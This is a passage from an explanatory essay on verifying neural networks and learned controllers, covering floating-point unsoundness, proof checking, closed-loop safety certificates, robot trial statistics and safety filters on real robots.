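Zhou and colleagues got round this by training 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs while resisting the usual searches for such mistakes. This gave them 206 known counterexamples that the tools would struggle to find, and any verifier that returned "holds" for one of these cases had to be wrong. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The 2026 competition included a newer version of the test, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, which produced that tool's only wrong answer of the year.

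### Proofs about numbers that computers don't have

A verifier without bugs can still prove something that is false of the network when it runs, because most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. If a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts the same number, an input of 1 gives 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 on the computer.

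The order of operations matters too, since subtracting first would have given the right result. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard file format for networks doesn't specify this order, and parallel hardware may change it from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can be sound for a network as defined mathematically but unsound for the network as it runs. They know of no method that is sound when the order varies unpredictably.

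For honestly trained networks, the practical effect seems small. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier whose code had been formally proven correct on three image classifiers. It issued false certificates, but only for permitted changes of about 0.000002 or less, while the standard tests allow between 0.14 and 0.3. A search at the standard sizes found no false certificates on real test images.

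Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while the network's behaviour in exact arithmetic stayed almost the same. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of the approved images, the search found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. For a classifier of colour photographs, it found such a nearby image for 370 of the approved images, or 7.9%. Rounding therefore poses little risk to a shop that trained its own network, but the risk is greater if the shop downloaded the weights from a stranger.

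To fix this, Murray also calculates a limit on the rounding error and approves an image only if there is room for both. The new certifier rejects all the refuted certificates and still takes only milliseconds per image. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has checked the theory behind the certifier, but the version Murray ran is a separate Python program without such a proof.

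The competition's organisers run each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the condition by less than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool that answered "holds". Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to a borderline query and both get points.

### Proofs that a small program can check

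A verifier can also output a proof of its result, so that people need only trust the program that checks the proof. For the toy network, the proof would have two cases, x below 0 and x above 0, with the lines for each. The checker in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) mostly goes through a tree of such cases and adds up multiples of equations. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker that is slower but uses exact arithmetic and is written in a language in which the checker itself can be proved correct.

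Proof length is also a problem. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof that none exists has to cover every case, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) says the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs by removing unnecessary steps. It also notes that verifiers still assume an ideal network, so even a checked proof may not account for rounding. Ladner and colleagues call compulsory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

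A G-code interpreter can have bugs too, but they are easier to catch than a verifier's. The interpreter turns `X40` into a move to 40, and anyone can compare the two. If it got this wrong, the first part would show it. If a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, the mistake has no visible effect until an input that violates the property turns up, which may be years later or never. Rounding is also less of a worry on a mill, where an error of a millionth of a millimetre in a coordinate moves the cut by the same amount. In a classifier, an equally small error can change the answer completely if two scores are nearly equal. A small proof checker would make verification about as easy to trust as the interpreter, because the checker would also be a simple, fixed program that many people can inspect.

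### The condition nobody can write

Better tools won't help if there is no output condition to check. Many of the competition's image queries test robustness, meaning that small changes to the input don't change the answer. Robustness is popular partly because no one has to specify what makes an image a frog. But as Murray and others define it, robustness compares the network's answers only with each other. If the network mistakes a frog for a cat, a verifier may be able to prove that it will keep making the same mistake when the pixels change slightly.

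Another way to handle this problem is to check the first network's output with a second network. In one benchmark, a network generates an image of a road with a car at a requested distance. Nobody can define "a car 20 metres away" as a condition on pixels, so the benchmark adds a second network that estimates the distance from the image, and requires the estimate to be close to the request. α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of the 21 queries and refuted it for 12. The eight proofs show only that the two networks agree, so the car may still be in the wrong place if the second network's estimates are wrong.

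The text benchmark has a similar gap. Part of it concerns chatbots that must admit to being machines when a user asks. A language model turns each user question into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons decides whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a machine. The input region is the smallest box that contains several rewordings of one question. That box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples in this benchmark may be things that no user could type. The proofs cover only whether the small network recognises the question, not what the chatbot replies, and no one has written the condition that would make a reply honest.

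Engineers could write conditions for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and they already knew roughly which way an aircraft should turn. For a network that takes camera images as input, "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, and engineers use a network because they can't write that definition.

For a controller, it is often easier to specify what the machine must do than what the network must output. For example, "the drone stays at least a metre above the ground" involves a single number and doesn't require a list of the right motor commands. But this is a closed-loop property, so proving it also requires a model of the drone.

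## Learned controllers proved safe together with the machine they drive

Suppose two identical mill axes receive the same commands but start a millimetre apart. A simple servo loop drives each axis towards the commanded position at k times its remaining distance, so the gap between the axes shrinks at k times its own size. With k at 20 per second, the gap halves every 35 milliseconds, whatever the commands are. Control engineers call this *contraction*, and proving it for this loop takes only a few lines. In 2026 researchers proved it for a neural network that flies a simulated drone, and other groups proved closed-loop safety for a drug-dosing network and for controllers built as digital circuits.

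### A tolerance from contraction

If c is the rate of contraction, then

gap after t seconds ≤ starting gap × e^(−ct)

Contraction also limits the effect of a disturbance. If something pushes the machine off course at a speed of at most w, the error grows by at most w each second, while contraction removes c times the error. The two balance when

error = w / c

Once the starting error has died away, the error can't be larger than w/c. With c at 2 per second and w at 0.01 millimetres a second, the limit is 0.005 millimetres. The earlier formula for following error, v/k, is the same calculation with the command's movement as the disturbance.

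This is the closest thing to a toolpath tolerance for a learned controller, because it gives a distance from a stated path before the first run. Yuan and Chai's bound does the same for a laser cutter with a conventional controller.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a network to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Ten numbers describe the drone's state: three for position, three for velocity, one for thrust and three for angles. Ordinary distance is a poor measure of error here, because an error in tilt soon becomes an error in position. The researchers therefore use a *metric*, a rule for measuring distance that can weight the ten numbers differently in each state. A second network learns the metric. The system contracts at rate c if

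MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ≤ 0

where M is the metric, Ṁ is its rate of change as the drone moves, and J describes how a small change in the state affects the state's rate of change. For the servo loop, M is 1 and J is −k, so the condition becomes −2k + 2c ≤ 0, which is true for any c up to k. For the drone, each term is a ten-by-ten matrix, and "≤ 0" means that the sum has no positive eigenvalue.

Harapanahalli and colleagues prove this over a whole region of states, since checking samples would leave the states in between unproven. They use bound propagation, as network verifiers do, to find a range for each of the 100 matrix entries across the region. The worst case is some combination of the entries' extreme values. There are more than 10³⁰ such combinations, but an older theorem reduces the number to check to 1,024. Training penalizes the networks for any violation, and the proof is complete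 when the violation reaches zero. The researchers started with a small region and enlarged it step by step. The whole process took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

In use, a motion planner supplies a path that the drone can fly and the commands that would fly it in a perfect world. The controller runs its network π on both the actual and the planned state:

command = planned command + π(actual state) − π(planned state)

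The path is therefore separate from the network, as on a mill.

The guarantee is much weaker than the example of 0.005 millimetres suggests. The proved rate is only 0.1 per second, so the error as measured by the metric takes about seven seconds to halve. Converting to ordinary distance can multiply the error by up to 7.1, because the metric's weights may vary between 1 and 50, and √50 is about 7.1. By the same calculation as above, an unmodelled drift of 1 millimetre a second could leave an error of up to 7 centimetres. Harapanahalli and colleagues don't give a bound of this kind. Their model has no wind or measurement error, and it doesn't limit how fast the controller may change the thrust and angles.

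The drone also has to start near its path, because the guarantee ends if an error carries the drone out of the proved region. The region allows tilts of up to 22.5 degrees, or 0.39 radians. With the simplest conversion between the two kinds of distance, the starting error can be at most 0.39 / 7.1, or about 5.5 centimetres if the error is entirely in position. In simulation, the drone recovered from random starts all over the region, which is 20 metres wide. Some flights left the region and came back, but the proof doesn't cover those.

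### Proofs with no time limit

A contraction metric is one kind of certificate. Another is a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that keeps falling until the system reaches its target, like the energy of a marble rolling to rest in a bowl. A *barrier function* assigns each state a number that starts positive and never falls below zero. Every forbidden state has a negative number, so the system can't reach one. A verifier only has to check what happens next from each state, and if the certificate's condition always holds, the proof covers unlimited time.

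Cruise control gives a simple example. A car is p metres behind a slower one, closing the gap at speed v, and can brake at a rate B. It needs v²/(2B) metres to stop closing in, so its safety margin is

margin = p − v²/(2B)

Full braking keeps this margin constant. A controller that brakes fully before the margin runs out will therefore never hit the car in front.

Finding such a function for a learned controller is difficult, and so is checking it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* introduced a method called VerSAILLE, which reuses proofs that control engineers already have:

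1. Engineers write down a *control envelope*, which lists the actions permitted in each state. For cruise control, full braking is always permitted. Other accelerations are permitted only if they leave enough room to brake later.
2. They prove that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. They do this in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control continuous motion. No network is involved yet.
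3. Software turns the envelope into a condition on a single decision: is this action permitted in this state?
4. A network verifier checks that the network's output meets the condition in every state the safety proof covers.

If the last step succeeds, the network is one of the controllers that the second step covers. An open-loop check therefore gives a closed-loop guarantee. (A machine could also check the condition before each action while it runs, as some safety filters do.)

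The conditions often contain squares such as v², which most network verifiers can't handle. The method splits them into linear pieces and then checks any apparent counterexample against the original condition. This took 47 to 300 seconds for cruise control. The researchers also tested eight networks that issue climb or descend advisories to aircraft, each with 270 ReLUs. With an intruder in level flight, two were safe and six were unsafe. In one failure, a network issued a climb advisory and then a descend advisory, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The proof for the two safe networks doesn't cover the "clear of conflict" advisory.

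### A dose every twelve hours

VerSAILLE needs an envelope already proved safe. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) built their proof from scratch for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Every 12 hours, it chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification is that the concentration never exceeds a fixed limit.

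The plant is a patient, whom the model treats as a single container that absorbs the drug at rate a and removes it at rate e. After each dose the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The peak comes after

ln(a/e) / (a − e)

hours. With illustrative rates of 1 and 0.1 per hour, that is 2.6 hours. If the container holds 40 litres, a dose of 750 milligrams adds 14.5 milligrams per litre at its peak. A patient who already has 25 milligrams per litre would reach 39.5, just below a limit of 40. A dose of 800 milligrams would exceed the limit.

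The network therefore has to meet one condition:

current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ limit

The proof is by induction on the doses. When a dose is due, the total is below the limit. If the interval between doses is long enough, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so what remains of them can only decline. The new dose's peak fits within the remaining margin, and the total is still below the limit when the next dose is due, so the same argument applies to any number of doses.

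The peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear and the network verifier Marabou can check it. Marabou checks every concentration up to the limit for a range of patients, such as adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms. Rocq, a proof assistant, checks the induction and the calculus. Vehicle, a specification language, produces the Marabou query and the Rocq statement from the same text, so both tools work on the same condition.

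Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, with no proof to check, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result. Marabou also can't handle strict inequalities, so when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the researchers require the network to output less than a tiny amount, which the proof counts as zero.

The proof depends heavily on the model of the patient. Someone has to supply the patient's absorption rate, elimination rate and volume, and if the kidneys start removing the drug more slowly, each peak will be higher than the proof assumes. The model also assumes the drug is taken by mouth, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections by drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. The printed theorem adds up only the doses the network ordered, so it leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. The same reasoning would cover that drug if it had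 already passed its peak.

The specification also doesn't require the treatment to work, so a network that ordered almost no treatment would pass. Sirman and colleagues built theirs to show that a network can meet the safety condition, and they didn't evaluate how well it treats patients.

### Following every possible state

A verifier can compute the reachable set directly, without an envelope or a certificate. It starts with a box that contains all permitted starting states, calculates where the system could be one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for that many steps. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran worked backwards from the forbidden states.

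Exact reachable sets soon become complicated, so most tools enclose them in simpler shapes. This is sound because the enclosure contains every state the system can reach, but it also contains some that the system can't. Suppose the states form an upright square that turns by 45 degrees at every step, and each time the tool turns its previous box and draws a new upright box around it. Each box is about 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the square has made a full turn, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square. If the box touches an obstacle, the verifier can't determine whether the machine would.

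These errors build up, so many proofs of this kind cover only a fixed number of steps. But if all the states reachable at the next step lie within the current set, no later step can leave that set, and the proof covers unlimited time.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. This means no program can correctly determine, for every such system, whether it can reach a given state. A tool can still succeed on particular systems if it can return "unknown" for others.

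Today's tools can handle only small systems. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested their tool CLIPPER on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state dimensions (the numbers needed to describe the state) and 10 to 50 time steps. The specification is false in four of the problems. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, taking from half a second to 14 minutes. None of the six tools in the comparison solved the remaining two, a quadrotor with 12 state dimensions and a docking spacecraft with only 4. The researchers also replaced continuous motion with separate time steps.

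The networks are also much smaller than the image classifiers in open-loop proofs, because a closed-loop proof has to cover every state the machine might reach. VerSAILLE's largest network has 270 ReLUs, and the drone's controller has 64 hidden neurons.

### A controller that is a circuit

A simpler kind of learned controller can make the calculation easier. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) train controllers that are digital circuits. The circuit compares each measurement with a series of thresholds and turns the results into bits. With thresholds at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres, a distance of 12 metres becomes 1100. Small lookup tables each turn six bits into one, and a second layer of tables does the same with the results. For each motor, the circuit counts the ones and looks up the corresponding action in a final table.

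Training determines the contents of the lookup tables and the wiring between them. On four of five simulated robots, the circuits scored about as well as ordinary networks. On the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the circuits scored 7,500 and the ordinary networks scored 11,500.

The thresholds divide the possible states into cells, and the circuit gives the same action everywhere in a cell. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues trained circuits for cruise control with 81 thresholds each for distance and relative speed, which gives 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells. Anyone could print the whole policy as a table and look up how hard the car will brake in any situation, which makes it much easier to inspect than a file of weights. But in 1,000 trial runs each, five such controllers crashed between 12% and 33% of the time.

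The table gives the action for each cell but not where the action leads. In this benchmark a car can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times as hard as a real one. If it is 10 metres behind the car in front and closing at 40 metres a second, full braking uses up 8 metres of the gap and leaves 2. If the controller waits one control step, a tenth of a second, the gap shrinks to 6 metres, but braking still needs 8. A crash is now unavoidable, though the cars won't touch for another two steps.

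A repair therefore has to change the decision that made the crash unavoidable, which may come several steps before the crash. The researchers' method, ReachECO, works like this:

1. Calculate the reachable boxes step by step, including the states between control steps. Split each box at the cell boundaries so that the controller's action is the same throughout the box.
2. If a box can lead to a forbidden state, look for a different action that avoids it.
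3. If no action helps, go back one step and look for an action there that leaves a safe way to continue. Keep going back until one turns up.
4. Collect the changes needed to prevent all the failures found so far. Several failures may involve the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that prevents them all, and tries to stay close to the original policy.
5. Add a patch to the circuit that recognises the changed cells and corrects their actions. Then resume the calculation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

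Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, either with a certified controller or with "unknown". Their calculation also allows for rounding errors.

| Benchmark | State dimensions | Requirement | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (5 controllers) | 2 | Never hit the car in front | 153 on average | 19 seconds on average |
| Spacecraft docking (3 controllers) | 4 | Stay below a speed limit until docked | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
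| Car among obstacles (1 controller) | 4 | Avoid two obstacles on the way to a goal | 39 | 42 seconds |

The cruise-control proofs cover unlimited time, and the repaired controllers had no crashes in their trial runs. When the researchers supplied the formula for the states in which a crash is unavoidable, the repair took 2 seconds and changed 91 cells on average. Without that formula, ReachECO must search several steps ahead to find those states, which takes a lot of computation when mistakes take a long time to show.

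The docking problem has the same dynamics as the one that none of the tools in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison could solve. The speed limit depends on the distance to the dock and is about 0.4 metres a second at 100 metres. ReachECO had to follow the spacecraft for more than 850 one-second steps. Kresse and colleagues trained their own circuits instead of verifying the benchmark's network, so the results aren't directly comparable. Each circuit has about 689 million cells, far too many to print. One of the three circuits broke the speed limit in 24% of its trial runs from the starting region, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells.

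The car among obstacles had no collisions in 1,000 trial runs, but the calculation found a possible violation at the third step. Some of the cells that ReachECO changed are in places the trial runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the patch prevented a rare crash or the boxes were too large.

### When the controller misreads the state

These three 2026 proofs all assume that the controller knows the true state of the plant. A cruise controller that reads 12 metres when the gap is 9 may look up the wrong cell. If a blood test reads 2 milligrams per litre too low, the dosing network may choose a dose that takes the patient above the limit by the same amount. When the measurement error has a known bound, lowering the limit by that bound is an easy fix. An encoder's manufacturer can give such a bound, but nobody has a reliable one for a network that estimates position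 from camera images.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) took their error bounds from test data instead. They studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second, which must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing camera's images, and a simple formula uses those estimates to steer. The researchers assumed that the network made the worst possible error within the bounds at every moment. They proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds with bounds wide enough to cover 99.68% of the errors in the test images.

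The remaining 0.32% is about one image in 310. A single bad estimate probably wouldn't take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof doesn't cover it. The images also came from a flight simulator, so larger errors might be more common with a real camera in rain.

The same method can handle a neural controller. Lin and colleagues applied it to a rover that drives in the dark, where its position estimate becomes less certain until it switches on its headlights. They calculated how long the rover could safely leave the lights off. In a simpler rover test, a standard tool that tracks sets of states marked a potentially unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large.

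Their method is more precise because it calculates a safety value at every point of a grid, but the grid limits it to small systems. With 100 points per state dimension, the simpler rover test needs a million points, and the ten-dimensional drone would need 10²⁰.

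## Robot policies judged by trials and restrained by safety filters

A humanoid robot has too many state dimensions for the grid calculation that worked for the rover. The Unitree H1 has 19 joints, whose angles and speeds make 38 numbers, so a grid with 100 points for each number would have 10⁷⁶ points. Even that grid would leave out the camera images and whatever the robot is supposed to pick up. Nobody can prove much about such a robot's policy as a whole, so developers count how often it succeeds, and some put a small fixed program between the policy and the motors.

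### Brackets on a car production line

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. Parada (2026) presents it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable model of this type.

Google DeepMind tried Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. Another model kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%. Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's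 *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

Another Chinese report, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), cites Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

What counts as one trial also matters. If a trial is a single bracket and a car needs ten, the robot gets all ten right about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), assuming independent failures. A 96% success rate is much more impressive if a trial is a full set of brackets.

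The success rate of the model's predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, varied widely by task, according to the company's own figures in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Apollo picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%. With a different pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time and completed a task with a dustpan 32% of the time.

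Google DeepMind reports that the new model's success rates across more than 200 real tasks were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task. If these are relative increases, as they appear to be, a 100% gain means the success rate doubled, so the baseline must have failed at least half the time on that type of task.

### A humanoid driven by a language model

General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes.

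The practice adds written notes but doesn't change the model's weights. A person can read and correct the notes before the test begins, much as a machinist can read G-code. But the notes only influence the model's actions, and the scenes are new, so nobody can work out from the notes where the robot's hand will go.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The supervising model does roughly the programmer's job, but the controller below it is also learned, so unlike a mill's servo loop, it has no measured tolerance.

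### Why 96% isn't a tolerance

A shop's claim that its mill cuts circles round within 20 µm describes the size of the error. A success rate measures how often a robot policy fails, but not how badly. Putting a bracket in the wrong container and dropping it on someone's foot each count as one failure.

The robot also has no prescribed path against which to measure error. It may reach into the bin from either side, as long as the bracket ends up in its container.

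The two claims also differ in how well they generalize beyond the conditions tested. A mill's errors change gradually, so a test at one speed is a good guide to similar speeds. The bulb figures show that a robot's results on one task may not predict its results on a similar one. Unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in use the same hand, bulb and socket, yet the results differed by 56 percentage points.

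### What a hundred trials can show

A robot that succeeds in 61 of 100 trials doesn't necessarily have a true success rate of 61%. A slightly worse robot could have been lucky. If p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials, the usual measure of the uncertainty is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.61 × 0.39/100) ≈ 0.049

Going about two standard errors either side of the observed rate gives a range of 51% to 71%. The Wilson interval, a somewhat better method, gives 51% to 70%. Ranges calculated in these ways contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

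The table applies the Wilson interval to other results. Nobody outside the project knows how many trials produced the 96% at Mercedes-Benz, so any of the last three rows could apply to it.

| Result | Range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 61 of 100 | 51% to 70% |
| 24 of 25 | 80% to 99% |
| 96 of 100 | 90% to 98% |
| 960 of 1,000 | 95% to 97% |

These ranges assume that the trials are independent draws from the conditions the robot will meet. The humanoid test had only ten tasks. Suppose a model passed all ten episodes of six tasks and one of the other forty episodes. It would score 61, but as evidence about how it would do on an eleventh task, that result is closer to 6 successes out of 10 than to 61 out of 100. The Wilson interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 31% to 83%.

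For safety, the interesting case is a robot that hasn't failed yet. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A robot that fails 3% of the time has a 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance, or just under 5%, of getting through 100 trials without a failure. In general, if a robot completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

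Showing that a robot injures someone in fewer than one task in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an injury. At a minute each, that is three weeks of non-stop work, which is feasible for a robot that sorts brackets all day. But if the developers then retrain the policy, its weights change, and strictly speaking they have to start the count again.

More trials don't help if the robot will work in conditions that differ from the tests. A thousand runs in a well-lit factory are poor evidence about a dim one, and statistics from those runs don't account for the difference. Mills have the same problem, but their engineers have a short list of the conditions that matter, while nobody has a complete list for a policy that works from camera images.

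### A filter between the policy and the motors

A safety filter checks each action the policy produces against fixed limits and changes it if necessary, so it doesn't need to predict what the policy will do. The common design uses a control barrier function h, which is negative in every forbidden state. Proofs about whole controllers use barrier functions with the same property, but the filter checks one action at a time while the machine runs.

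Picture a robot hand that slides along a rail towards a wall. It is d metres from the wall, approaches at speed v and can brake at up to B = 1 metre per second squared. The safety margin is the one from the cruise-control example:

h = d − v²/(2B)

As long as h isn't negative, the hand can still stop in time. The filter doesn't wait for h to reach zero and then slam on the brakes. It limits how fast h may fall:

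rate of change of h ≥ −λh

With λ at 2 per second, h may fall by at most 1 metre a second when it is half a metre, and by at most 0.2 metres a second when it is a tenth of a metre. It can approach zero but can't cross it. For this h, the condition works out as a limit on the hand's acceleration a towards the wall:

a ≤ B(λh/v − 1)

Suppose the hand is moving at 1 metre per second, so it needs half a metre to stop, and the policy keeps commanding an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

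| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | What the motor gets (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

At 2 metres the filter doesn't change the policy's action. At 1.25 metres it halves the acceleration, and at 0.75 metres it makes the hand brake. If the policy had output full braking at 0.75 metres, the filter would not have changed it, because the rule only sets an upper limit on acceleration. The required braking never exceeds what the hand can deliver, since λh/v can't be negative unless h is negative.

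With one axis, the permitted action nearest to the policy's is the smaller of two numbers. With many joints, a computer has to solve a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. Of the joint commands that meet every limit, it finds the set closest to the policy's, measured by total squared difference. If every limit is linear in the joint commands, the computer can solve the problem fast enough to repeat it at each control step.

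### Limits on a real humanoid

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put such a filter on two real robots, a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm and the Unitree H1. The filter enforces limits on the joints' positions, speeds and torques and keeps parts of the robot from hitting each other. The optimisation solves for the joints' accelerations because all these limits are linear in them.

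The researchers wrote two versions, which define "nearest to the policy's action" differently. One keeps the torques as close as possible to the policy's torques. The other keeps the accelerations close to those that the policy's torques would produce. The two versions differ because the joints affect each other, so a small change of torque at one joint can noticeably change the motion of several others.

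The H1's training method already discouraged violations by randomly ending practice runs when the robot broke a limit. On the real robot, the resulting policy still broke the limits 10.04 times a second. The filter cut that rate by 92%, to 0.80 a second. On the Kinova arm, it eliminated violations.

The first result is strong evidence that training a policy to respect a limit is much less effective than enforcing the limit. But enforcement still left 0.80 violations a second, or 48 a minute, although the idealised form of the method allows none. The count includes joints moving slightly too fast and joints moving far too fast, so it is hard to say how much these violations matter.

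There were no violations in simulation. On hardware, however, unexpected forces make the filter's predictions of how the robot will respond to a torque less accurate. The H1 has no force sensors, so the software estimates outside forces from the joint encoders and a motion sensor. Smoothing the estimate to remove noise delays it, so when a foot hits the ground, the force changes faster than the estimate does. Muraccioli and colleagues think this delay probably contributes to the remaining violations of the speed limits.

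They also calculate how much such errors can cost. If the actual acceleration never differs from the predicted one by more than δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most

δ / λ

If δ is 0.5 radians per second squared and λ is 10 per second, for example, δ/λ is 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second. This is the same calculation as the error bound w/c for a contracting system. An engineer could therefore set the filter's limit a little below the real one, but only with a reliable figure for δ.

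### Handing over to a backup controller

A shield, in the usual sense, replaces an unsafe action instead of looking for the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a simple linear controller as the backup. This controller has an invariant set, a region of safe states that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control.

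The shield could keep the machine inside the invariant set at all times, but that set is often much smaller than the safe region. Goodall's shield therefore also allows *recoverable* states. A state is recoverable if the machine can take the learned policy's next action, switch to the backup, and return to the invariant set within a fixed number of steps without leaving the safe region.

On the rail, the backup could be full braking. Suppose the hand is 0.75 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre a second, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The hand would advance 0.105 metres, reach 1.1 metres a second, and then need another 0.605 metres to stop under full braking. The total of 0.71 metres is less than the distance to the wall, so the shield allows the action. At the next step the same acceleration would fail the check,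 and the backup would stop the hand 4 centimetres from the wall. The barrier filter was already making the hand brake at 0.75 metres, so this shield intervenes later but more abruptly.

Goodall's shield uses a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that Rupenyan and colleagues used for tuning, to predict what will happen. The model learns how the machine behaves from the machine's own data, so no one has to describe that behavior in advance. The shield allows an action only if recovery is sufficiently likely given the uncertainty in the model's predictions.

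The guarantee is therefore a probability. If the shield allows a risk of ε at each step, the total risk over T steps is at most ε × T. One of Goodall's illustrations, a pole balanced on a moving cart, shows the predicted states with 99.99% confidence. A risk of 0.01% at every step would give a bound of 10% over 1,000 steps. Lowering that bound to 1% would require a risk of no more than 0.001% per step. The true risk may be much lower, since adding the risks gives the worst case.

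Goodall reports no violations on a suite of simulated control tasks, and higher rewards than several other safe-learning methods. The learned policy can be any neural network, because the proof concerns only the backup and the predictions. But the theorem assumes that somebody has already found a backup controller and an invariant set, and that the size of the disturbances is known. It also assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated, meaning that predictions it makes with 99.99% confidence are right 99.99% of the time. A linear controller that balances a pole is easy to design, but nobody has such a simple backup for a humanoid carrying a tray down the stairs.

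### Too cautious, too late or simply wrong

Filters can make robots too cautious. On the rail, this depends on λ. With λ at 0.5 per second, a hand moving at 1 metre a second would have to start braking more than 2 metres from the wall, although it needs only half a metre to stop. With λ at 10, it could keep its speed until 0.6 metres from the wall. That leaves a margin of only 10 centimetres, which the hand would cover during a sensor delay of a tenth of a second. Muraccioli and colleagues set these numbers by experiment for each robot.

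They answer the complaint by arguing that strict limits during training can be worse. Such limits can stop a policy from exploring and slow its learning, and changing one later means retraining the policy. A filter leaves the policy as it is, and an engineer can change the limits at deployment. They found that the robots did their tasks as well with the filter as without it when no limit applied.

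A more serious problem is that there may be no permitted action left. The rule Muraccioli and colleagues use for joint positions, in its simplest form, is

a ≤ −λv + (λ²/4) × distance to the limit

This formula doesn't include the motor's braking power, which enters the optimisation as a separate limit on torque that can conflict with the formula. If λ is 4 per second and the hand on the rail is 1 metre from the wall, moving towards it at 2 metres a second, the rule requires the hand to brake at 4 metres per second squared, but it can manage only 1. The optimisation then has no solution, and the hand will hit the wall because it needs 2 metres to stop. Muraccioli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee lapses in such cases and that safety then depends on fallback mechanisms.

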